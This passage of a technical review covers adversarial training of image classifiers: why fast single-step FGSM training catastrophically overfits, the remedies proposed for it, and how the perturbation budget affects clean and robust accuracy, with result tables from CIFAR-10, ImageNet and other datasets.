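| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Clean image, early stopping | 8/255 | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
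| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Random, early stopping | 16/255 | 70.93 | 40.38 |

Starting from the previous batch's perturbation works nearly as well as starting from random noise, even though that perturbation was computed for different images. Starting away from the clean image therefore seems to matter more than how the starting point is chosen. A step of 16/255 reaches the edge of the ball from any starting point, and training with it fails just as training from the clean image does. In a finer sweep, robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255 but was zero for steps above 11/255.

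Tramèr and colleagues had already combined FGSM with a random start in 2017, in a method called R+FGSM. It shifts each pixel value up or down by ε/2 at random and then takes a half-size FGSM step, so each value ends up either unchanged or moved by the full ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, R+FGSM training gave an average robust accuracy of 34.58% over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Switching to a uniform start raised the average to 72.92%, and also using a full-size step raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

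Because FGSM is a weak attack, the researchers also checked that the robustness was real. They trained small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and used an exact solver to count the test images on which no perturbation of up to 0.1 could succeed. The proportion was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. On ImageNet, where exact verification is infeasible, FGSM-RS had 43.43% robust accuracy under PGD at 2/255, compared with 43.28% for free adversarial training. At 4/255, the figures were 30.18% and 31.08%. The clean accuracy of FGSM-RS was 3.5 points lower than that of free training at 2/255 and 5 points lower at 4/255.

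### What happens in catastrophic overfitting

The runs with 0.00% robust accuracy in the table suffered catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM from the clean image at 8/255. Up to about epoch 23, FGSM was almost as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD dropped suddenly from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

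Catastrophic overfitting is easy to detect because, unlike robust overfitting, it shows up on the training images. *Fast is better than free* runs five-step PGD on a single training batch after each epoch and stops training if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping early preserves some robustness but lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points, as the table shows.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took only 75 batches. In a run with checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer moved images in a harmful direction. PGD with three steps of 2/255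 did not reveal the collapse, since accuracy under that attack rose to 86%, so a test for catastrophic overfitting needs enough steps.

A collapsed network can resist a large FGSM step but fail against a smaller one in the same direction. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) applied FGSM steps of different sizes to a network trained at 8/255 and found that accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to classify images near the distance where the training attack puts them, but not those between that distance and the original image. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop at these intermediate distances. Consistent with this, *Fast is better than free* found that successful PGD perturbations lay further inside the ball for a collapsed network than for a robust one.

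### Why a random start helps

*Fast is better than free* attributes the benefit of a random start to more varied training examples, which come from all over the ball. FGSM from the clean image produces only corner perturbations, which change every pixel value by the full budget, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed, partly because ten-step PGD trained a robust network in their experiment using only corner perturbations. A lack of examples inside the ball therefore can't by itself cause the collapse.

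They argued that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. For d pixel values, they showed that the average ℓ2 length of an FGSM-RS perturbation is at most

√d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 ).

With ε = 8 and α = 10 in brightness steps, the formula gives a perturbation length of about 7.1√d, compared with 8√d for plain FGSM. With α = 16 it also gives 8√d, which is consistent with the collapse at that step size.

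Length matters because FGSM assumes that the loss is linear within the ball. Near an image, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. FGSM maximizes the first two terms and ignores the third, which grows with the square of the perturbation's length. Shortening a perturbation from 8√d to 7.1√d without changing its direction reduces the ignored term by about a fifth.

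If perturbation length is what matters, a shorter step from the clean image should work as well as a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with a step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping, the network reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with a step of 8/255. A random start is therefore unnecessary at this budget. But a shorter step only postpones the problem, because training never uses perturbations from the outer part of the ball, which limits robustness at larger budgets.

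### Penalizing changes in the gradient

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proposed GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the loss closer to linear so that FGSM can use the full step. It adds

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

to the training loss, where η is random noise within the ball and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two pixel values, gradients of (2, −1) and (1, −2) have a cosine of 0.8. Their signs agree, so FGSM takes the same step from either point. Gradients of (2, −1) and (−1, −2) have a cosine of 0, and FGSM would move the first pixel value in opposite directions from the two points.

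This cosine also fell sharply in the FGSM run that collapsed around epoch 23. The collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer, where even one filter could make the loss highly non-linear.

GradAlign is slow because lowering its penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. The published NeurIPS reviews of *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) put its training time at about twice that of other single-gradient methods, while *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) describes it as three to four times slower. Either slowdown removes much of the time saved over multi-step training.

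### Stronger noise without clipping

The random noise can't be very strong if the method then clips the combined perturbation to the ε-ball, because clipping can remove most or all of FGSM's contribution. Suppose ε is 8 brightness steps, the noise raises a pixel value by 15, and FGSM lowers it by 8. The total change is +7, only one step away from the +8 that clipping the noise alone would have given. If FGSM had raised the value instead, the clipped change would have been +8 with or without it.

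N-FGSM, which *Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced, avoids this collapse by treating the noise as data augmentation. It takes an FGSM step from the noisy image and doesn't clip the result back towards the clean image, so the noise can be stronger than ε. *Make Some Noise* found that larger budgets need stronger noise to prevent collapse.

N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter perturbations prevent collapse. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, adding it to a full FGSM step makes the perturbation longer on average. With noise drawn uniformly from −16 to +16 brightness levels and a step of 8, the typical change per pixel value is about 12 levels, against 8 for FGSM and 7 for FGSM-RS. The gradient is computed at the noisy image, so FGSM only has to be accurate over the final step, but that step is no shorter than in plain FGSM. The noise must therefore help in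 another way, perhaps by making it harder for the network to adapt to one fixed distance from the clean image.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. It first aligned the logits instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. It then removed the alignment, keeping only the noise on the image, and reports that this alone prevents collapse without the extra computation.

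### Learned starts

The starting perturbation can also depend on the image. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, trained a three-layer generator network alongside the classifier. The generator takes the clean image and the sign of the loss gradient at that image, and outputs a starting perturbation within the budget. FGSM then takes its usual step from that point. The generator is trained to raise the classifier's loss, while the classifier is trained to lower it.

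Jia and colleagues report better robustness than earlier single-step methods and results comparable to multi-step training. But their method computes the gradient with respect to the image twice, once for the generator and once for the attack step. Some of the improvement over FGSM-RS could come from the extra gradient rather than from learning where to start.

Other methods avoid a generator by reusing perturbations from earlier in training. One of these, FGSM-PGI, also penalizes differences between the predictions at the start and end of the attack. In Pan's comparison, 100 epochs of FGSM-PGI on a cyclic schedule gave 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points. Training that starts attacks from past perturbations can therefore remain stable through a long cyclic run, although this result also reflects the penalty.

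### Weight drift

To explain the collapse, Pan measured networks along the straight line between a moving average of earlier weights and the current weights. On lines that ended at a collapsed network, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. The loss therefore gave gradient descent almost no signal to reverse the collapse. The averaged network kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout because its weights follow the current weights only slowly.

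The proposed remedy resets the weights to this average if accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images drops more than eight points below its best value. Pan combined the reset with a loss that penalizes differences between clean and attacked logits. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Resetting one of the collapsing runs at a fixed epoch worked almost as well, giving 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the benefit comes from the averaged weights rather than from how the collapse is detected.

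The remedy is sensitive to the timing of the reset, though. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the reset in one run came an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the network finished with 7.94% robust accuracy. The remedy also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. Four successful runs are little evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

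### Trigger-like shortcuts

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a pattern to training images so that the network learns to associate it with a class. FGSM perturbations can reveal the correct label, so they could contain a similar pattern for each class that the network learns to recognize instead of becoming robust.

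To test this, Zhao and colleagues averaged the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that pushes individual perturbations away from their class average. On ResNet-18 at 16/255, FGSM-RS ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack without the term and 14.76% with it. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the term could also stabilize training in other ways. The explanation fits less well with their finding that, in collapsed networks, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely. They concluded that class-specific patterns made up only a small part of the perturbations.

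They also found that collapsed networks have a few weights far larger than the average for their layer. Penalizing these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs at 16/255. Final AutoAttack accuracy was 15.70% with a random start and 22.21% with a start based on past perturbations. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images could also bring a network out of collapse, but the collapse tended to return when adversarial training resumed.

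*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* likewise attributes the collapse to shortcuts that let the network appear robust, and disrupts them by perturbing the weights. The thesis also identifies abnormal adversarial examples, on which the loss is lower than on the clean image even though FGSM is meant to raise it. AAER, a penalty that discourages these examples, can prevent the collapse.

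### Second-order steps

SORA adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the random start, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α in the direction p. The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the loss peaks at a step size of

α / (1 − r), where r = p·g′/‖g‖₁.

Suppose the slope after a step of 8 is −0.6 times its original value. The peak is then at 8/1.6 = 5, so a smaller step would have raised the loss more.

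In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02 (about 5/255) and uses a moving average of r over earlier batches. It caps the step size at 2ε, then draws a random step for each pixel value between zero and that capped size. Training already computes both gradients, so this adds almost no computation. A fall in the cosine similarity between g and g′ can also be a warning sign. In one FGSM run, the fall began about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM.

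On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for nearly the whole run, so adapting the step made little difference. PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, required constant adjustment. With PreActResNet-18 at 8/255, SORA had 35.54% AutoAttack accuracy on PathMNIST, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 1.89% for AAER. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA scored 18.56%, N-FGSM 15.52% and AAER 17.18%.

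Teymourian and colleagues also removed SORA's components one at a time on PathMNIST. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without the adaptive step size, but only to 45.35% without the random variation between pixel values. In this test, the adaptive step size mattered far more than the random variation, which they had expected to help prevent collapse.

### Single-step and multi-step training compared

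Pan compared about 20 single-step methods on ResNet-18 at 8/255, using results from a benchmark Pan co-wrote. Training lasted 100 epochs with a cyclic schedule, and checkpoints were chosen by validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent, with standard deviations across seeds. Two of the strongest earlier single-step methods are NuAT, which penalizes differences between clean and attacked logits across a whole batch, and LIET, which tries to remove label information from the attack.

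| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 |
| FGSM from the clean image | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 |
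| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 |

Most of these methods beat plain PGD-AT, but its 44.33% here is low. Pang and colleagues obtained 48.51% with PGD-AT on the same architecture under different settings. PGD-AT with weight averaging is a stronger baseline, and the best single-step methods roughly match it on CIFAR-10. Pan's method is slightly ahead on CIFAR-100, where NuAT fails.

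The best single-step methods save less time than FGSM-RS originally did. The fastest of the strong single-step methods take 0.7 to 0.8 hours per run and Pan's method takes 1.05, compared with about two hours for PGD-AT. Pan's reset was never triggered on CIFAR-100 or in three of the four CIFAR-10 runs, so it was not the main source of the method's high scores.

FGSM-RS has a standard deviation of 5.33 points on CIFAR-10, which suggests that some runs collapsed early even at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it stable up to 9/255, but they used a shorter training setup based on *Fast is better than free*. A perturbation budget that works in a short run may therefore be too large for a longer one.

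### The budgets at which each remedy works

The next table lists the perturbation budgets at which each method worked or failed in these experiments. The results are for CIFAR-10 unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Worked at | Failed at |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | up to 6/255 | 8/255 |
| FGSM-RS | up to 9/255 | 10/255 |
| GradAlign | up to 16/255 | 16/255 in a later test |
| N-FGSM | 8/255 | 8/255 on PathMNIST |
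| Start from past perturbations | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| NuAT | 8/255 and 16/255 | 8/255 on CIFAR-100 |
| Weight-outlier penalty | 16/255 | – |
| Reset to averaged weights | 8/255 | 8/255 with plain FGSM |
| SORA | 8/255, including PathMNIST | – |

Evidence conflicts on whether GradAlign works at 16/255. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* credits it with extending single-step training to that budget, but training with it collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs. The best checkpoint had 17.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the final one had 0%. The right penalty strength λ may depend on the training schedule, which could explain the disagreement.

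Avoiding collapse at 16/255 also doesn't guarantee much robustness. ZeroGrad, which ignores very small gradients when computing the step, was stable in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs but finished with 10.87% accuracy under AutoAttack. NuAT finished with 18.06%. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests at the same budget, early stopping produced an FGSM-RS network with 22.24% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

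## The training budget from 4/255 to 16/255

By convention, most of the CIFAR-10 networks described so far were trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and most of the ImageNet networks with 4/255 or less. Raising the budget makes a network more resistant to large perturbations up to a point, but it lowers clean accuracy, and training becomes difficult well above 8/255.

### How the conventions arose

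The CIFAR-10 convention of 8/255 goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who trained at that budget in 2017. Most later papers kept it, which made their results comparable with the original ones, and RobustBench then adopted it as its standard. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), however, used 4/255 for CIFAR-10.

ImageNet budgets varied much more at first. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) lists a 2018 result for adversarial logit pairing of 27.90% accuracy under PGD-10 at 16/255. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* used only 0.005 (about 1.3/255) on a restricted version of ImageNet. *Fast is better than free* and *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) both used 2/255 and 4/255. The latter also went up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. RobustBench settled on 4/255 for ImageNet.

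The choice of 4/255 seems to be based more on practical considerations than on any study of what people can see. A photograph cropped to 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image, so an attacker can change far more values at the same budget. Clean accuracy also falls quickly as the budget grows. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.19% of ImageNet test images correctly. In a public series of ResNet-50 networks trained at budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255, clean accuracy is about 64% at 4/255, roughly 12 points lower than with ordinary training, and about 55% at 8/255.

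### What a budget assumes about the image

Adversarial training gives every image in the perturbation ball the label of the original. This is correct only if no permitted perturbation changes what the image shows. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined where this assumption fails on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the attacked images look the same as the originals. At 16/255, some look unchanged while others look partly altered. For example, one picture of a frog begins to resemble a deer, but training still labels it "frog". At 32/255, the changes are obvious and often turn the image into a different class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* used a budget of about that size to produce visible changes, and considered training against it impossible for the same reason.

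The limit differs between images. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that it depends largely on contrast, since a perturbation that barely marks a high-contrast object hides a faint one. They treat only perturbations up to 4/255 as invisible on SVHN because many of its house numbers have low contrast. They illustrate this with example images, so the thresholds are rough.

The appearance of a perturbation also depends on the network used to compute it. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network look like noise even when they are large, whereas those computed on a robust network tend to contain features of another class, because the robust network relies on those features. A white-box attack at 16/255 can therefore make a robust network misclassify an image that a person would also hesitate over, and this counts as a failure in robust accuracy at that budget.

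A network can be too robust. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies the opposite of the usual adversarial example, in which the true class changes but the network's prediction doesn't. A network whose prediction stays the same under every change within a large budget is more vulnerable to these examples.

### Sweeps under AutoAttack

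*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* reports CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES at different perturbation budgets. For each budget, the table below compares the network trained at that budget with the one trained at 8/255, both tested at that budget.

| Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack at that budget | AutoAttack at that budget, trained at 8/255 |
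|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.30 | 71.29 | 67.17 |
| 6/255 | 85.13 | 59.91 | 58.66 |
| 8/255 | 82.26 | 49.13 | 49.13 |
| 10/255 | 80.09 | 38.47 | 40.25 |
| 12/255 | 76.49 | 31.60 | 32.13 |

(The paper's caption gives 8/255 as the test budget for every network in the series. That can't be right, because 71.29% at 8/255 would put a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 alone among the best entries on RobustBench. The numbers only make sense if each network faced its own training budget.)

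If attacks stay within 4/255, training at 4/255 gives six points more clean accuracy and four points more robust accuracy than training at 8/255. Against attacks above 8/255, a larger training budget brought no benefit. The network trained at 8/255 was slightly more robust at 10/255 and 12/255 than the networks trained for those budgets, and more accurate on clean images. ARoW, the paper's own method, shows the same pattern with smaller gaps.

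Other methods lose clean accuracy faster. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, the clean accuracy of N-FGSM, a single-step method, fell from 87.40% at 4/255 to 79.05% at 8/255, 69.36% at 12/255 and 61.20% at 16/255, or eight to ten points for each additional 4/255. If a network trained with a single-step method keeps its clean accuracy at a large budget, its training may have collapsed. One method in the same tests had 74.87% clean accuracy at 16/255 but 0.00% accuracy under PGD-10.

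### Training budget against test budget

In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) used PGD-AT to train ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 12/255. They tested each network at many budgets with PGD-20 rather than AutoAttack. Each column below shows one network's robust accuracy in percent.

| Test budget | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
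|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.85 | 79.08 | 76.69 | 71.01 |
| 4/255 | 56.39 | 65.46 | 68.50 | 65.20 |
| 6/255 | 35.31 | 50.31 | 58.60 | 58.97 |
| 8/255 | 19.37 | 36.20 | 48.77 | 52.53 |
| 10/255 | 9.63 | 24.41 | 39.64 | 45.67 |
| 12/255 | 4.28 | 15.48 | 31.17 | 39.27 |

A network trained at 4/255 has 36.20% robust accuracy when attacked at 8/255, 12.6 points below the network trained at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 is also three points more robust than the 4/255 network against attacks at 4/255, although it is less robust at 2/255.

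Sridhar and colleagues found that the best training budget was always larger than the test budget. For ResNet-18, the best training budget was 2/255 against attacks of 1/255, 4/255 against 2/255, 8/255 against 4/255 and 11/255 against 6/255. They recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training budget until validation accuracy under the expected attack begins to fall.

The TRADES series contradicts this advice, since the network trained at 4/255 was clearly better at that budget. AutoAttack doesn't explain the disagreement, because the gap remained under PGD-20, where the same TRADES networks scored 72.22% and 68.50%. Training is a likelier cause. Sridhar and colleagues report clean accuracies of around 85% at every budget, while other sweeps show a steep decline, so their small-budget networks may have been weaker than necessary. Overdesigning also helped less on a larger network.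 On WideResNet-28-10, training at 8/255 instead of 4/255 gained 0.9 points at 4/255, and training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 gained 1.0 points at 8/255, margins small enough that they could disappear under AutoAttack.

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that training at a smaller budget than the test budget worked best, the opposite of overdesigning. Of five networks trained at budgets from 1/255 to 12/255, the one trained at 4/255 was the most robust to PGD at 8/255. However, RobustBench lists the method's released network at 92.80% clean accuracy but only 29.35% under AutoAttack, so the sweep probably shows only which network best resisted that PGD attack.

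For 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with several objectives at both budgets. GAMA is a strong white-box attack, here with 100 steps.

| Objective | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| PGD-AT | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
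| TRADES with AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 |
| TRADES with AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 |

As expected, doubling the training budget for PGD-AT raises accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and accuracy at 8/255 by 2.4 points. The same change makes TRADES worse in every column, including at 16/255, the budget used in training.

The attack that TRADES uses during training may be responsible. In a separate experiment, Addepalli and colleagues trained a variant of TRADES with AWP at a fixed 16/255, using an attack that maximizes cross-entropy instead of the KL divergence. Its clean accuracy was almost identical to that in the last row (71.64%), but its accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 was ten points higher, at 25.91%. The two runs also differ in other settings, so this is a strong hint rather than proof.

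### Why large budgets are hard to train

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate the problem with a model that has a single weight θ. The input is x = 1 and the loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), so training should make θ negative. An attacker who can move x by up to ε raises the loss to

log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)).

Suppose training starts near θ = 0. Without an attacker, the loss has slope 0.5 there. With one, the slope is ½(1 − ε) for negative θ and ½(1 + ε) for positive θ. At ε = 0.6, the slope on the negative side is 0.2, so θ still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. At ε = 1.2, the slope on that side is −0.1, so moving θ either way from 0 raises the loss. The best choice is then θ = 0, which ignores the input. Liu and colleagues likewise proved that, above some budget, no linear classifier with three or more classes has a lower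 adversarial loss than one that ignores the input.

The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but their early training looks similar. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and followed the first 2,000 updates. At larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights stayed closer to their starting values and the training error fell more slowly. In narrow networks, every ReLU unit in a layer can come to output zero for every image. No gradient then passes through that layer, and the network keeps giving the same answer for every image.

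Late in training the problem is the reverse. In the one-weight model, the slope jumps by exactly ε at θ = 0, because the worst perturbation switches from one end of the permitted range to the other. For a deep network, Liu and colleagues bound the difference between the gradients at two nearby sets of weights by

L₁‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are constants that describe how quickly the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The second term doesn't shrink as the weights get closer, so the gradient can change abruptly however small the step. In the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but grew with the budget in adversarial training, which means that the weights were still bouncing around when the run ended.

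They also measured the curvature of the loss at the end of training and found sharper minima at larger budgets. Sharp minima tend to go with a larger gap between training and test robustness, so this could be another reason why large budgets give disappointing robustness on test images. The CIFAR-10 measurements stop at 8/255, so applying them to 16/255 is an extrapolation.

### Raising the budget during training

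If large budgets mainly hurt at the start, training can begin with a small one. Liu and colleagues raise the budget over a warm-up of D epochs, either linearly or along a cosine curve. After d epochs, the cosine version gives

ε(d) = ½(1 − cos(πd/D)) · (ε_max − ε_min) + ε_min,

limited to values between 0 and the target budget. With ε_min = 0 and ε_max = 8/255, a quarter of the way through the warm-up the budget is 1.2/255 on the cosine curve and 2/255 on the linear one. On MNIST, at a target of 0.4, this let training succeed over a wider range of learning rates. Warming up the learning rate instead did not have a similar benefit.

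The full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, repeats the cycle. On CIFAR-10, it resets the learning rate and the budget at epochs 100 and 150 of 200, saves a network at the end of each period and combines the predictions of the three networks. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 at 8/255, converted from the paper's error rates.

| Training | Budget | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
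|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period, one network | constant | 81.38 | 42.74 | 43.40 |
| One period, one network | cosine | 81.57 | 43.84 | 44.23 |
| One period, one network | linear | 81.45 | 44.31 | 44.55 |
| Three periods, three networks | constant | 79.00 | 49.71 | 49.02 |
| Three periods, three networks | cosine | 80.10 | 50.29 | 49.46 |
| Three periods, three networks | linear | 79.74 | 50.27 | 49.32 |

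Under the DLR attack, warm-up adds about one point of accuracy to a single network and less than half a point to the ensemble. Resetting the learning rate and combining three networks adds 5.6 points even with a constant budget. Some of that gain may come from less robust overfitting, because the single network comes from the last of 200 epochs while the ensemble includes one from epoch 100. The ensemble needs no extra training, but classifying an image requires running three networks instead of one. On VGG, an older architecture, linear warm-up raises the single network's clean accuracy by 4.7 points and barely changes its robustness.

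Addepalli and colleagues trained for a target of 16/255 with a schedule that holds the budget at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then raises it linearly to 16/255 at the last epoch. Clean accuracy was 77.16%, compared with 71.64% for the variant of TRADES with AWP trained at a fixed 16/255. Accuracy under GAMA was higher than that variant's at 8/255 (50.49% against 47.59%) but lower at 16/255 (24.93% against 25.91%). The schedule's average budget is 8.5/255, which may explain why the result resembles a compromise between the two budgets.

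The budget can also vary between images. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) trains a WideResNet-34-10 at 4/255 until epoch 80 and then sets a separate budget for each image according to its vulnerability. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.16%, compared with 51.92% for plain adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 0.6 points higher.

### Friendly adversarial training

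Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the attack early instead of changing the budget. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind TRADES, proposed it in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. They argue that a full PGD attack pushes images far across the decision boundary, into regions that belong to other classes, and that a network can't fit both the adversarial images and the images already there.

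FAT runs PGD but checks the prediction before each step. Once the network misclassifies the image, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, one step changes a pixel value by at most 1.6/255. If the network first misclassifies an image after three steps, each pixel value has changed by at most 4.8/255, and with τ = 1 the attack ends at 6.4/255 or less. Only images that take more steps to misclassify are changed further. As the network becomes more robust, the attacks run longer, so the training examples automatically become harder. Stopping early also saves computation.

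With τ = 0, an image that the network already misclassifies receives no perturbation. This setting gave the lowest robustness, as the experiment behind MART would suggest, and the highest clean accuracy. Robust accuracy levelled off above τ = 2 while clean accuracy kept falling, so Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 3.

The paper that introduced FAT compared it with PGD-AT on ResNet-18 at training budgets from 0.03 to 0.15, testing mainly at 8/255. PGD-AT improved slightly at first, then failed at budgets above about 0.06 (just below 16/255). FAT still worked at larger budgets, although with τ = 3 it too declined above 0.09. Under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss, neither method did well above 0.075. The budget at which PGD-AT fails depends on the training recipe, since Addepalli and colleagues' PGD-AT network trained at 16/255 still had 46.21% accuracy under AutoAttack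 at 8/255.

On WideResNet-32-10, raising FAT's training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.13% to 49.86% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.34% to 87.00%. The PGD-20 attack used a budget of 8/255 in both cases. The survey mentioned above lists the 49.86% beside "16/255", the training budget, so readers could easily mistake it for robust accuracy at 16/255.

The gain was smaller when Zhang and colleagues combined FAT with TRADES. Training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 added 1.1 points under PGD-20 and only 0.07 points under the Carlini and Wagner attack. RobustBench lists the released network at 53.51% under AutoAttack, barely above the 53.08% of the original TRADES network.

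Addepalli and colleagues' tests show more clearly that FAT trades robustness at 16/255 for clean accuracy. When trained at 16/255, FAT had 75.27% clean accuracy, ten points more than PGD-AT trained at the same budget. Its accuracy was 47.34% under AutoAttack at 8/255, one point higher than PGD-AT's, but 22.93% under GAMA at 16/255, nearly four points lower. FAT stops many attacks well short of the budget, so its training at 16/255 is milder than PGD-AT's.

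### Allowing the label to change

Addepalli and colleagues' own method, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), addresses the frog that begins to look like a deer. The "oracle" is a person who labels the image. Training follows the rising schedule described above and treats every perturbation in the usual way up to 12/255. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of batch:

- In one, the attack is free to change the image's appearance. The target for the attacked image is a mixture of the network's prediction on the clean image and its prediction on a version perturbed at least as strongly.
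- In the other, the attack maximizes cross-entropy minus LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. This favours perturbations that fool the network while leaving the image's appearance alone, and the target is the clean prediction.

Suppose the network gives "frog" 90% on the clean image and 30% on the strongly perturbed one. If these predictions are mixed with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the target for "frog" is 78%, so the network may become less certain as the frog becomes less recognizable.

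The next table compares OA-AT with TRADES and AWP at nearly equal clean accuracy. The last column uses Square Attack and another gradient-free attack because their perturbations leave the image looking the same to a person.

| Network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES with AWP | 80.47 | 49.87 | 27.20 |
| ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.24 | 50.88 | 29.56 |
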